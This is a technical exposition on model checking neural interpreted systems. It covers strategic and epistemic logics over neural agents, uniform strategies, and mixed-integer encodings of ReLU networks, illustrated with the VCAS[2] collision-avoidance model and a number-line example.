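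The difficulty of checking a strategic property depends on what the agents can observe and remember. For finite systems whose agents see the whole state, checking a formula of the original alternating-time logic takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. If agents see only part of the state and choose each action from their current observation alone (uniform memoryless strategies), the problem becomes Δ₂P-complete, as Jamroga and Dix show in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it if it gets instant answers to NP questions. If agents also remember everything they have observed, most versions of the problem are undecidable, according to Schobbens. In *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga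 call the uniform memoryless version arguably the most appropriate one for multi-agent systems, but theoretically hard.

These results concern finite systems and formulas without a step limit, so they do not transfer directly to a NIS, but the underlying difficulty does. Whether ⟪Γ⟫X φ is true in a state depends only on that state and its possible successors, so a solver can search for a single initial state in which the formula fails. Uniformity, however, links decisions in states that may be on different runs. The obvious method is to try every uniform strategy. Lomuscio and Raimondi bound the number of uniform strategies by multiplying, over the agents in Γ, the number of actions raised to the power of the number of local states. One agent with two actions and ten local states has up to 2^10 = 1,024 uniform strategies. An agent in a NIS can have infinitely many local states, and there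 are then infinitely many strategies to try.

In the VCAS[2] experiments, each initial set fixes the climb rates and the accelerations come from a list of eleven, so the ownship's pilot can be in only finitely many local states after a few steps. A uniform check on that system is therefore possible in principle, but Akintunde and colleagues did not attempt one.

### What a positive verdict means when perception is faulty

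Perception errors are the main reason to verify a neural agent, and the non-uniform reading can miss them entirely. On the number line, one can replace the perception network and compare:

| Network's output | Percepts at x = −1 and x = 1 | ⟪a⟫X home in bATL* | Can one action per percept succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −1 and 1 | true | yes |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 and 1 | true | no |
| always 0 | 0 and 0 | true | no |

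The verdict is the same whether the sensor is perfect, ambiguous or broken, because percepts affect whether a strategic formula holds only through the protocol. Here the protocol permits both actions for every percept.

In VCAS[2] the protocol does depend on the percept, because the pilots have to obey their advisories. A bad advisory can rule out the accelerations that would have kept the aircraft apart, which may make ⟪own⟫X^k safe false. If the formula is true, the networks leave the ownship's pilot a way to safety, but the pilot may not have the information to find it. In each experiment, the initial states differ only in relative altitude, over a range of four feet. The pilot's local state does not include the relative altitude, so it is the same in all of them. The formula could be true because one acceleration works at 50 feet and a different one at 51.

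Negative verdicts on ⟪Γ⟫ formulas are more informative. bATL* allows every uniform strategy, so if ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ is false, no uniform strategy can bring about φ. For ⟦Γ⟧, the positive verdict carries over. If ⟦int⟧X^k safe is true, even an intruder's pilot who always guessed correctly could not rule out safety, so a real one cannot either. The non-uniform reading can overestimate what agents are able to do, which makes it cautious about an adversary but optimistic about an agent one wants to rely on.

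bATL* also does not reflect improvements in what the agent records. Suppose the agent on the number line has three steps to reach 0 and a private state that can record whether it has ever perceived 2. It can then start with +1. From x = −1 this takes it straight to 0. From x = 1 it arrives at 2, perceives 2, records this and moves −1 twice. Without the record, no uniform strategy works from both starting points, because the agent perceives 1 again on the way back and has to repeat its first action. In bATL* the agent can reach 0 within three steps with or without the record.

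An engineer who needs a stronger guarantee can get one without changing the logic, by writing the strategy into the protocol. If the protocol permits exactly one action in each local state, the agent never has to guess which action to take, and Lomuscio and Raimondi note that the formulas then again express what agents can enforce. For the aircraft, the rule might be "always choose the stronger of the two accelerations that the advisory permits". A positive verdict on ⟪own⟫X^k safe would then mean that a pilot who follows this rule is safe at step k from every initial state, whatever the intruder does. A negative verdict would rule out only that rule, and the engineer would have to propose another. On the number line, percept 1 allows only two rules, and both fail.

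## What an agent knows when it perceives through a network

bATL* has no knowledge operator K_a, although a NIS contains everything needed to define one. Akintunde and colleagues specify that agents are aware only of their local states, so agent a knows φ in a global state exactly when φ holds in every reachable global state where a has the same private state and the same percept. The consequences and encodings described here follow from this definition, but nobody appears to have published or implemented them for neural agents.

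### What the percept leaves open

If an agent's private state is the same in two situations, it can tell them apart only if its network gives different outputs. The inputs that produce a given output, or percept, form a level set of the network. For example, if the network computes |x| on the number line, the level set for percept 1 is {−1, 1}, so an agent with percept 1 does not know the sign of x. Because the networks are piecewise-linear, each level set is a finite collection of pieces defined by linear constraints. The agent can also rule out any input that no run produces.

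In VCAS[2], the previous advisory selects the network, and the new advisory then overwrites the previous one. A pilot who sees "descend at least 1,500" and has no record of the previous advisory has to consider the level sets of every network that could have produced the current advisory.

Knowledge formulas can detect poor perception that the strategic formulas miss. For the three perception networks compared earlier on the number line, bATL* gave the same verdict on whether the agent can reach 0. What the agent knows at x = 1 differs each time:

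| Network's output | Does the agent know that x = 1? | Does it know that x is −1 or 1? |
|---|---|---|
| x | yes | yes |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | no | yes |
| always 0 | no | no |

The pilots in VCAS[2] are often in the position of the agent in the middle row. Suppose the ownship is descending at 5 ft/s and the intruder is 80 to 84 feet above it, climbing at 5 ft/s. As in the earlier example, the ownship may accelerate at −7.33 or −9.33 ft/s² and the intruder at 7.33 or 9.33. If the ownship's pilot chooses −7.33, the relative altitude one second later is between 97.33 and 102.33 feet, and "safe" means more than 100. The pilot's climb rate is −12.33 ft/s in every case, so the pilot could learn whether the aircraft are safe only from the new advisory. This would require the network to switch advisories at exactly 100 feet for both of the intruder's possible climb rates, which training it to give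 good advice does not encourage.

K_a describes a perfect reasoner who knows the whole model, including the network's weights, and draws every valid conclusion from the current local state. A human pilot will usually know less. If K_own safe is false, even perfect reasoning from the local state would not let the pilot conclude that safe holds. If it is true, that conclusion follows from the local state and the model, but the pilot may not be able to work it out.

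### Whether the agent has a clock

K_a is defined over all reachable states, regardless of how many steps it takes to reach them. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007) use this definition for ordinary interpreted systems in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) calls it the observational view and lists MCMAS among the model checkers that use it. Under this view, an agent has a clock only if its local state contains one.

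This can matter even over a single step. Suppose the agent on the number line sees |x| and also records its last action. It chooses −1 and then perceives 2. If it knew that only one step had passed, it would know that x = −2, because starting from 1 would have taken it to 0. But the run 1, 2, 3, 2 also ends with last action −1 and percept 2. Without a clock, the agent cannot exclude that run, so it does not know the sign of x.

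Without a clock, knowledge is also an unbounded property. Any system can be extended with a blind agent that has one action, an empty private state and a network that always outputs 0. This agent's local state is the same in every global state, so at the start it knows φ exactly when φ holds in every state the system can reach. Checking such a formula is as hard as checking reachability with no step limit, which Kouvaros reports to be undecidable.

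A modeller can get around this in two ways. The first is to add a step counter to the agent's private state, so that only runs of the same length matter. In VCAS[2], adding τ would be enough, because every encounter in the experiments starts at τ = 25 and τ falls by 1 each second. The second option is to consider only runs of up to N steps. This makes the problem solvable but can overestimate what the agent knows, because a longer run might end in the same local state with φ false.

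### Refuting knowledge with two linked runs

Some knowledge formulas need no new method. Consider "whenever the percept is c, agent a knows φ". This is equivalent to "whenever the percept is c, φ holds". If φ holds in every reachable state with percept c, then it holds in every state that a cannot distinguish from such a state, because those states have percept c too. The other direction holds because an agent can know only what is true. Cimatti, Gario and Tonetta (2016), in *A Lazy Approach to Temporal Epistemic Logic Model Checking*, prove the corresponding theorem for systems without networks. For an agent with a clock, bATL* can already express such a requirement for step k:

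⟦Γ⟧X^k (p ∨ φ),

where Γ contains all the agents and the environment, and p is the basic fact "the percept is not c". With everyone in Γ, the operator ⟦Γ⟧X^k covers all runs of k steps. Checking that a network raises no false alarms is therefore also a check of what its alarm lets the agent know.

Knowledge adds something to a specification when the condition concerns a fact outside the agent's local state, as in "if the aircraft are safe after k steps, the ownship's pilot knows it". A counterexample requires two runs that end in the same local state for the pilot, one with the aircraft safe and the other with them unsafe.

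A single mixed-integer program can search for such a pair. It contains two copies of the system, with states x_0, …, x_k for one run and y_0, …, y_m for the other, and these constraints:

1. Both x_0 and y_0 are initial states.
2. In each copy, a permitted joint action leads from each state to the next. The two copies choose their actions independently.
3. Agent a has the same private state and the same percept in x_k and y_m.
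4. The condition ψ holds in x_k, and φ is false in y_m.

If the program has a solution, the formula "if ψ holds after k steps, a knows φ" is false, and the solution describes the two runs. If it has no solution, no run of length m refutes the formula. With a clock, only m = k needs checking. Otherwise the modeller has to try every m up to the chosen limit.

Without the condition ψ, the formula becomes "after k steps, a always knows φ". Its counterexample is again a pair of runs, but if the agent has a clock, a single run on which φ fails after k steps can serve as both members of the pair. The formula then means the same as "φ holds after k steps on every run". Without a clock, the pair is necessary, since φ may fail only on a run of a different length. On the number line, for example, x is always −1 or 1 at step 0, so a blind agent with a clock knows this at step 0, but a blind agent without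 a clock does not, because x may be 0 after one step.

The two copies double the number of network evaluations. In the first second of a VCAS[2] encounter, one network of 315 units runs for each of the two aircraft, so one step of the linked program contains 4 × 315 = 1,260 units.

#### Initial states must stay together

Splitting the initial set and checking each part separately gives wrong answers for knowledge, as it does for strong uniformity. If the number line system starts only at x = 1, an agent with a clock and percept 1 knows at step 0 that x = 1. If the system starts only at x = −1, the agent knows that x = −1. Checking these two cases separately succeeds both times, even though the real agent does not know where it started. A correct check must let the two runs start in different parts, so four parts require 16 ordered pairs.

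The VCAS[2] experiments use four initial sets, each four feet wide and centred on a relative altitude of −30, 10, 50 or 90 feet. A knowledge check on one of these sets would assume that the pilot knows from the start what the relative altitude is to within four feet.

Enlarging the initial set, for instance by replacing a circle with a polygon that contains it, adds runs and can only reduce what the agent knows. If the agent knows φ in the enlarged system, it therefore also knows φ in the original. But it may know φ in the original without knowing it in the enlarged system, because the run that causes the doubt may start outside the circle.

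#### Real-valued percepts

Requiring equal percepts works well for nine advisories but can mislead when percepts are real numbers. Suppose the network on the number line computes ReLU(x) + 0.999·ReLU(−x). The percept is 0.999 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, so the agent formally knows the sign of x. A solver's rounding tolerance, which Akintunde and colleagues left at 10^−6 in their experiments, can also blur such differences.

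One remedy is to treat two percepts as indistinguishable when their corresponding numbers differ by at most a chosen margin, which takes two linear constraints per number. With a margin of 0.01, an agent cannot tell 1.00 from 1.01 or 1.01 from 1.02, but it can tell 1.00 from 1.02. As a result, an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, which standard knowledge, as Lomuscio and Penczek present it, rules out.

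#### Knowledge about knowledge

Refuting nested knowledge formulas takes longer chains of runs. To refute "if ψ holds after k steps, the ownship's pilot knows that the intruder's pilot knows φ", the solver needs three runs. In the final states, the ownship's pilot cannot tell the first from the second, the intruder's pilot cannot tell the second from the third, and φ is false in the third. A counterexample to common knowledge can be a chain of any length, so no fixed number of runs covers every counterexample.

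### Proving that some state gives knowledge

A modeller may need to check that an agent never learns a fact φ, for example that an opponent never learns an aircraft's position. Refuting this requires finding a reachable state such that *all* reachable states in which the agent has the same local state satisfy φ. A mixed-integer feasibility program can search for the first state, but it can't express the condition on all the others. Adding a second copy of the system's constraints only requires that some second run reaches a state with the same local state.

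For a fixed local state, the question splits into two ordinary ones, whether some run ends in that state and whether some run ends in it with φ false. The agent acquires knowledge of φ there if the first answer is yes and the second is no. If there are finitely many local states, one can check each of them. After one second in VCAS[2], the ownship's pilot has at most two possible climb rates and nine possible advisories, which gives at most 18 local states and, with one program per question, at most 36 programs.

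Cimatti and colleagues developed a way to avoid checking every local state. Their method handles systems with infinitely many states, but their models contain no neural networks. One of their examples is a secret ballot in which each person's vote is a whole number and a jury sees only the total and its own guess. The requirement is that the jury never knows that its guess of the first person's vote is right. The method runs as follows:

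1. Replace the knowledge formula with a placeholder that may be true or false in any state.
2. Ask an ordinary model checker for a run that violates the resulting property.
3. For the states on that run, check whether all reachable states with the same observation satisfy φ, and compare the answer with the placeholder's value.
4. If they disagree, add the correct value for that observation as a constraint and return to step 2. If they agree throughout, the run is a genuine counterexample.

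In the ballot, the method finds that if everyone votes 0, the total is 0 and the jury can deduce every vote.

The alternative to the step-by-step method is to compute in advance all the states in which the agent knows φ. In tests on a model of batteries and sensors, this took more than an hour when the observer remembered its last five observations, while the step-by-step method took 53 seconds. With a memory of 40 observations, the model had 20 real variables and more than 500 Boolean ones, and the step-by-step method still finished in about 16 minutes.

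For a NIS, each check in step 3 would be a mixed-integer program. With a clock, a step limit and finitely many local states, the loop must end, because each round settles at least one new observation. With real-valued percepts it might go on forever. Cimatti and colleagues reduce this problem by generalising each answer from one observation to a region where possible, but their procedure is still incomplete when there are infinitely many observations. Their running times are weak evidence of how the method would perform on neural agents, since the checks in step 3 would contain hundreds of ReLU units for each simulated second.

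### Knowing which action works

Like the robber at the safe, the agent on the number line with percept 1 knows that it has a winning action, so the formula K_a ⟪a⟫X home is true at both starting points. The formula allows a different action in each state the agent considers possible. Knowing which action works requires one action that succeeds in all of these states. This condition is strong uniformity for a single step.

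A solver can also check this stronger condition with linked copies. To show that an agent can reach a state where it knows of no action that works, the solver needs one run for each permitted action. All the runs must end in the same local state, and in each run the corresponding action must fail for some response by the other agents. The number line example needs two runs. The run that starts at −1 shows that action −1 fails, and the run that starts at 1 shows that action +1 fails.

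For plans with several steps, each uniform strategy needs its own counterexample, so the number of copies grows with the number of strategies.

In the VCAS[2] experiments, the ownship's pilot does not have to guess which acceleration to choose when only one step remains. As in the earlier comparison of the two formulas at k = 1, only one edge of the unsafe band is within reach, even though the initial relative altitudes span four feet. The same acceleration is therefore best at every altitude in the range. If ⟪own⟫X safe is true in all initial states, that acceleration keeps the aircraft safe from all of them, and a pilot who has a clock and knows the initial set can identify it. This argument fails over several steps because the networks may issue different advisories at slightly different altitudes.

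### Published work on knowledge and neural networks

As of 2026, no one appears to have published a check of a knowledge operator on agents that perceive or act through neural networks. Kouvaros's overview describes work on knowledge for agents with programmed rules, but for neural agents it covers only bounded temporal and strategic logics. Kouvaros and colleagues mention that interpreted systems can support logics of time and knowledge, but they use a temporal language for their own model. The properties in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* are also temporal. Akintunde and colleagues propose a richer specification language as future work but don't mention knowledge.

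Researchers have combined strategies and knowledge in formulas about agents without neural networks. Lomuscio and colleagues have verified such formulas on interpreted systems, and *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) uses their model checker, MCMAS, to check what agents know under access control policies. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds knowledge operators to alternating-time temporal logic and checks formulas by exploring the state space. This cannot be done state by state when altitudes are real numbers.

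Work on programs may offer a better starting point. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) builds on a method that translates statements about knowledge in programs into first-order logic, where variables may be real numbers. First-order logic can directly express "there is a state such that all indistinguishable states satisfy φ". A ReLU network is in principle a program of this kind, since each unit amounts to an if-then-else statement. It is an open question, however, whether solvers could handle hundreds of units under such alternating quantifiers.

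*Continuous Modal Logical Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to neural agents but does not prove anything about them. It applies knowledge and belief operators to a simulated swarm of five rovers, one of which has a faulty internal model that misplaces a chasm. Learned random dynamics represent what the swarm knows and what the faulty rover believes. During training, a numerical bound for "the swarm knows that a collision is possible" rises above 0.3, which the paper presents as confirmation that the swarm has this knowledge. However, the number depends on training, and a proof of K_a would have to cover every run of the system. The separate belief operator is useful because K_a cannot describe a rover that is wrong about where the chasm is.

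Other researchers have applied logics of knowledge to classifiers, which are networks or other programs that assign inputs to categories. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) uses an operator [X]φ, which is true for an input if φ holds for every input with the same values for the features in X. This has the same form as K_a for an observer who sees only those features. In one example, a classifier rejects every applicant who is female and owns no property, so an observer who knew only these two facts about Alice would know that it rejects her application. An agent in a NIS instead sees the network's output and has to infer facts about the input.

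Dehkordi, Alizadeh and Movaghar (2020), in *Linear Temporal Public Announcement Logic*, define a classifier's knowledge as the set of categories it assigns to an image and to all images close to it. If the set contains only one category, they count the answer as verified. Several classifiers can pool their knowledge by taking the categories their sets share. For example, {cat, dog} and {dog, fox} together give {dog}. If the sets share nothing, as with {cat} and {dog}, they call the system's knowledge inconsistent. This cannot happen with K_a, because two agents cannot know contradictory things about the same state. A classifier that labels a picture of a cat and all similar pictures "dog" would count as knowing that the picture shows a dog, so the definition measures whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct.

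*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) uses whole datasets as possible worlds. This suits statistical properties of a classifier, but not what an agent knows at one moment. In *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022), the uncertainty is about which classifier one is dealing with. The logic covers a single agent, and the paper leaves the extension to several agents for future work. The definition of K_a in a NIS instead assumes that the agent knows its network exactly. A modeller could relax this assumption for a finite list of candidate networks by storing the index of the actual network in the environment's state, where the agent cannot see it. The agent would then know only what follows from its percept under every candidate on the list.

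## Translating the question into a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a list of linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. It is feasible if some assignment of values satisfies every constraint. Akintunde and colleagues turn the question of whether S ⊨ φ into one about feasibility, which a commercial solver can answer. The altitudes, climb rates and network outputs become real-valued variables. Binary variables, which are 0 or 1, record which piece of a ReLU applies, which advisory scores highest, and which action an agent takes.

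### One ReLU unit

Let v be the input of a unit and z = max(0, v) its output. Suppose that v always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Akintunde and colleagues encode the unit with a binary variable δ and four inequalities:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ v
- z ≤ u·δ
- z ≤ v − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give z = v, and the first then requires v ≥ 0. The third becomes z ≤ u, which always holds because v ≤ u. If δ = 0, the first and third give z = 0, and the second then requires v ≤ 0. The fourth becomes z ≤ v − l, which always holds because v ≥ l. At v = 0, both values of δ are allowed and give z = 0. The solutions are therefore exactly the correct pairs of input and output.

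This is an instance of the big-M method, in which a large constant M switches a constraint off when the binary variable takes one of its two values. The simplest version uses the same M for both bounds, with l = −M and u = M.

If M is too small, the program can produce a false proof. Suppose the modeller sets M = 1 but v can reach 2. If δ = 1, the output must equal 2 but be at most 1. If δ = 0, it must equal 0 but be at least 2. The program therefore has no solution for any network input that leads to v = 2, so the solver misses every counterexample among those inputs.

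If M is too large, the answer is still correct but takes longer to find. MILP solvers typically use branch and bound. They first ignore the whole-number requirement and let each δ take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve. If the relaxation is infeasible, so is the original program. Otherwise the solver picks a δ with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and continues with each branch.

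In the relaxation, adding the inequalities z ≤ M·δ and z ≤ v + M·(1 − δ) gives z ≤ (v + M)/2. For a unit whose input lies between −1 and 1, the largest output that the relaxation allows is:

| M | At v = 0 (correct output 0) | At v = 1 (correct output 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500.5 |

Suppose a counterexample requires z ≥ 2, which is impossible. With M = 1, the relaxation is infeasible and the solver stops after one linear program. With M = 10, the relaxation allows z ≥ 2, so the solver must rule out δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately. In a program with hundreds of units, such unnecessary branches can multiply.

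Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the effect on a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 units, checking whether any small change to an image changes its label. Each image took 3.52 seconds on average with separate values for l and u, and 4,598 seconds when they replaced both with the larger of the two. Most of the extra time went into calculating the bounds, but the time to solve the final program also rose, from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

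The four inequalities are the best possible if one knows only the range of v. However, v is a weighted sum of other units' outputs, and constraints that use those outputs directly can make the relaxation tighter. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, describe a compromise that splits the sum into groups. Using a single group gives the same relaxation as the big-M encoding. Using one group per input gives the tightest relaxation for a single unit, but the extra variables may make the whole program slower to solve.

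### A whole network and its highest-scoring output

Encoding a whole network takes a linear equation for each unit's input and the four inequalities for its output. The network on the number line, which computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two binary variables and eight inequalities. A VerticalCAS network with 315 units needs up to 315 binary variables and 1,260 inequalities. The program's size grows in proportion to the network, but the time to solve it can grow much faster.

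A VerticalCAS network returns nine scores, s_1 to s_9, and the program has to identify the highest. Tjeng and colleagues give an encoding of the maximum that works here too. Let l_i and u_i be the bounds on score s_i, and let U_i be the largest upper bound among the other scores. The variable y stands for the maximum, and each score has a binary variable a_i:

- y ≥ s_i for every i
- y ≤ s_i + (1 − a_i)·(U_i − l_i) for every i
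- a_1 + a_2 + … + a_9 = 1

For the one score with a_i = 1, the first two constraints give y = s_i, so this score is the highest and advisory i becomes the new percept. For every other score, the second constraint has no effect because its right-hand side is at least U_i.

Bounds on the scores can reduce the number of binary variables. If one score always lies between 2 and 5 and another between −1 and 1.5, the second can never be the highest, so the modeller can leave out its binary variable.

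### One transition of the system

Let x and y each stand for a list of variables that describes a global state. Akintunde and colleagues write C_σ(x, y) for the constraints that y is the state that follows x. Here σ specifies the permitted action of each agent and of the environment, by its number in the agent's list. For VCAS[2], these constraints consist of four parts:

1. The old advisory and climb rate of each aircraft determine the acceleration that action number σ stands for.
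2. Linear equations compute the new climb rates, relative altitude and τ.
3. The constraints for the networks compute the new scores.
4. The constraints for the maximum choose each aircraft's new advisory.

The first part consists of rules such as "if the advisory is number 4 and the pilot does not yet comply, the acceleration is −g/4". Solvers accept such rules as indicator constraints, written (δ = 1) ⇒ c, which require the linear constraint c to hold whenever δ is 1. An indicator constraint has the same effect as a big-M constraint, but the modeller doesn't have to supply the constant M.

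The third part could require all nine networks for each aircraft, because the old advisory determines which network computes the scores. In the model with one equipped aircraft, Akintunde and colleagues include only the networks for advisories that are still possible. For example, if the old advisory must be "clear of conflict", the program contains one network instead of nine.

The rules for formulas assume that an agent has the same number of permitted actions in every state. A pilot who already complies with the advisory has only one permitted action, acceleration 0, while other pilots have two. One can list acceleration 0 twice for the compliant pilot, since the duplicate does not change what the pilot can achieve. For agents that are only neural networks, Akintunde and colleagues instead add dummy successors, marked as invalid, to states with too few successors. They also attach to every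 basic fact the condition that the state is valid. This works for formulas about *some* successor, but a formula about *all* successors becomes false wherever there is a dummy, even if it is true in the real system. Listing a real successor twice avoids this problem.

### Rules for formulas

The single-program encoding has five rules for translating a formula φ into a set of constraints on the state variables x. These constraints have a solution for a given state exactly when φ is true there.

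- **Basic fact.** The constraints describe the states in which the fact is true, such as −100 ≤ h ≤ 100 for "NMAC".
- **φ or ψ.** A binary variable δ decides which part must hold: (δ = 1) ⇒ the constraints for φ, and (δ = 0) ⇒ the constraints for ψ.
- **φ and ψ.** The program contains the constraints for both.
- **⟪Γ⟫X φ.** There is one binary variable for each joint action of Γ, and these variables sum to 1. There is one copy of the successor state for each joint action of the other agents. The chosen action of Γ applies to all the copies, and φ must hold in every copy.
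- **⟦Γ⟧X φ.** There is one copy of the successor state for each joint action of Γ. Each copy has its own binary variables, which sum to 1 and choose the other agents' reply. Again, φ must hold in every copy.

The encoding turns "there is an action" into binary variables and "for all actions" into copies of the successor state. The table applies the last two rules to VCAS[2], where each pilot chooses between two accelerations.

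| | ⟪own⟫X safe | ⟦own⟧X NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the successor state | two, one for each acceleration of the intruder | two, one for each acceleration of the ownship |
| Choices | one choice of the ownship's acceleration: δ_1 + δ_2 = 1 | one reply by the intruder in each copy: δ_11 + δ_12 = 1 and δ_21 + δ_22 = 1 |

In the left column, the same ownship acceleration must work in both copies, while in the right column the intruder's reply may differ between them. The copies are possible only because each agent has finitely many actions.

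To encode a formula about several steps, one first rewrites it with one-step operators and then applies the rules from the outside in. Each copy of the first successor state gets its own copies of the second, with new variables. The agents' choices in one copy therefore do not restrict their choices in another, even if an agent's local state is the same in both, so the program allows non-uniform strategies. The number of copies multiplies with each step. An alternative to one large program is to split the problem into many smaller ones.

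### Searching for a counterexample

It would not be enough to encode φ itself, add the constraints for the initial states and check that the program is feasible. This would show only that φ is true in *some* initial state, and S ⊨ φ requires it to be true in all of them. Akintunde and colleagues therefore search for an initial state in which φ is false:

1. Negate φ and push the negation inwards to the basic facts, swapping "and" with "or" and ⟪Γ⟫X with ⟦Γ⟧X.
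2. Encode the negated formula with the five rules.
3. Add the constraints for the initial states.
4. Give the program to the solver. If it is infeasible, φ holds in every initial state. If it is feasible, φ fails, and the solution contains an initial state in which it fails.

To check ⟪own⟫X^2 safe, for example, the solver looks for an initial state that satisfies ⟦own⟧X ⟦own⟧X NMAC. A solution includes the initial altitude and the intruder's response to every choice the ownship's pilot could make in each of the two seconds. A counterexample to a strategic formula is therefore a tree of possible runs, whereas a single bad run is enough to refute "the aircraft are always safe".

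The correctness theorem states that the procedure reports a failure if and only if S ⊭ φ. The procedure is therefore sound, meaning it never wrongly reports that a property holds, and complete, meaning it always determines whether the property holds. The proof uses a lemma that a state satisfies a formula exactly when the formula's program has a solution with x equal to that state. The lemma follows by induction, since each rule encodes the definition of its operator. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real solvers allow small rounding errors.

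A MILP can express "at most" but not "less than", so the facts in a property should be strict, which makes their negations non-strict. In VCAS[2], for example, "safe" is strict and "NMAC" is not. If a property contains a non-strict fact e ≥ c, Akintunde and colleagues suggest replacing it with e > c − ε for a small ε, which they say loses completeness. However, a positive verdict then proves only that e exceeds c − ε, so the method is no longer sound for the original property. Replacing the fact with e > c is safer, since the only possible error is a false alarm when e equals c.

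A similar problem arises where a rule jumps from one value to another. If two advisories tie for the highest score, the constraints for the maximum let the solver pick either one, although the real system always picks the same one. This can only add solutions to the program, so infeasibility still proves the property, but a reported counterexample may depend on a tie that the real system would resolve differently.

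### A worked example

The number line needs one change before it can serve as an example of a two-step property. So far the agent has had to move by −1 or +1 at every step, so it could reach 0 but not stay there. Now there is a third action, 0, and the protocol depends on the percept:

- If the percept is below 0.5, the agent must stand still.
- Otherwise it must choose −1 or +1.

The agent again starts at x = −1 or x = 1 with percept 1, and its network computes |x|. Let "near" mean −0.5 < x < 0.5, and let "far" mean x ≤ −0.5 or x ≥ 0.5. The property is ⟪a⟫X^2 near, which is the same as ⟪a⟫X ⟪a⟫X near. Its negation is ⟦a⟧X ⟦a⟧X far.

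The agent has at most two permitted actions, so the rule for ⟦a⟧X creates two successor states, y_1 and y_2. Each of these has two successors, giving w_11, w_12, w_21 and w_22. The environment has only one action, so there are no replies to choose.

A binary variable m records whether the agent has to move. It obeys (m = 1) ⇒ p ≥ 0.5 and (m = 0) ⇒ p ≤ 0.5, where p is the percept. The agent's first action is then −m and its second is +m. When the agent must stand still, both are 0, so the protocol lists the same action twice. The program consists of these constraints:

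1. The initial position x is 1, or −1 in a second program, and the initial percept is 1, so m = 1.
2. After one step, y_1 = x − m and y_2 = x + m.
3. The percepts are p_1 = ReLU(y_1) + ReLU(−y_1) and p_2 = ReLU(y_2) + ReLU(−y_2). Each ReLU stands for its four inequalities.
4. The variables m_1 and m_2 depend on p_1 and p_2 in the same way as m depends on p.
5. After two steps, w_11 = y_1 − m_1, w_12 = y_1 + m_1, w_21 = y_2 − m_2 and w_22 = y_2 + m_2.
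6. Each of the four final positions is at most −0.5 or at least 0.5.

The program has eleven binary variables: three for the protocol, four for the ReLU units and four for the "or" in the last constraint. It leaves out the final percepts, which do not affect the result.

Once the initial position is fixed, the first five constraints determine all six successor states:

| State | Actions | From x = 1 | From x = −1 |
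|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | first | 0 | −2 |
| y_2 | second | 2 | 0 |
| w_11 | first, first | 0 | −3 |
| w_12 | first, second | 0 | −1 |
| w_21 | second, first | 1 | 0 |
| w_22 | second, second | 3 | 0 |

A counterexample requires all four final positions to be far from the origin. From either starting point, the agent can move to 0, where its percept forces it to stay. Therefore, w_11 and w_12 are 0 from x = 1, and w_21 and w_22 are 0 from x = −1. Both programs are infeasible, so the system satisfies ⟪a⟫X^2 near. The strategy behind this proof is still non-uniform.

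The verdict now depends on the network, unlike in the earlier one-step example, because the protocol uses the percept to decide whether the agent may stand still. Suppose the network computes |x| + 0.7. At position 0 the percept is 0.7, so the agent has to move away again. From x = 1 the four final positions become −1, 1, 1 and 3, all far from the origin. The program is feasible, and the solver reports x = 1 as a counterexample.

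### Calculating bounds in advance

The big-M encoding needs a lower and an upper bound on the input of every unit before the solver starts. Tight bounds also reduce the number of binary variables. If the bounds show that a unit's input can never be negative, its output always equals its input, and if they show that the input can never be positive, the output is always 0. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable, and each one needs one linear equation and no binary variable.

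There are three main ways to calculate the bounds:

- **Interval arithmetic** computes the range of each unit from the ranges of the units in the previous layer. It is fast but ignores the connections between units. Sosnin and Tsay note that the resulting bounds loosen exponentially with the depth of the network.
- **Linear bound propagation** describes each unit's range by linear expressions instead of two numbers, so it keeps track of some of these connections.
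- **Optimisation** asks a solver for the smallest and largest input of each unit. With the full mixed-integer program the answers are exact, but every unit requires two programs, or 630 for one VerticalCAS network. With the relaxation, the bounds are looser but much cheaper to compute.

The number line shows the difference between the first and third methods. Suppose the agent starts anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3, with |x| as its initial percept. This percept is at least 0.7, so the agent must move (m = 1). The position y_2 then lies between 1.7 and 2.3, so both units that process it are stable and the agent must move again.

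The position y_1 lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so either unit's input could be positive or negative. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit's output between 0 and 0.3, and therefore the percept p_1 between 0 and 0.6, which does not settle whether the agent must stand still. But the two outputs can't both be 0.3, because one unit receives y_1 and the other −y_1, and the relaxation captures this. By the earlier formula, the outputs are at most (y_1 + 0.3)/2 and (−y_1 + 0.3)/2, which add up to 0.3. The percept is therefore at most 0.3, which is below 0.5, so the agent stands still throughout this range. The program is infeasible, and the solver does not need to branch. This one check covers every starting point between 0.7 and 1.3.

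Tjeng and colleagues combine fast and slow methods in what they call progressive bounds tightening. They begin with interval arithmetic and use a linear program only for units not yet shown to be stable, because a tighter bound on a stable unit would not improve the encoding. In their experiment on handwritten digits, this reduced the average time for calculating bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds without weakening the encoding.

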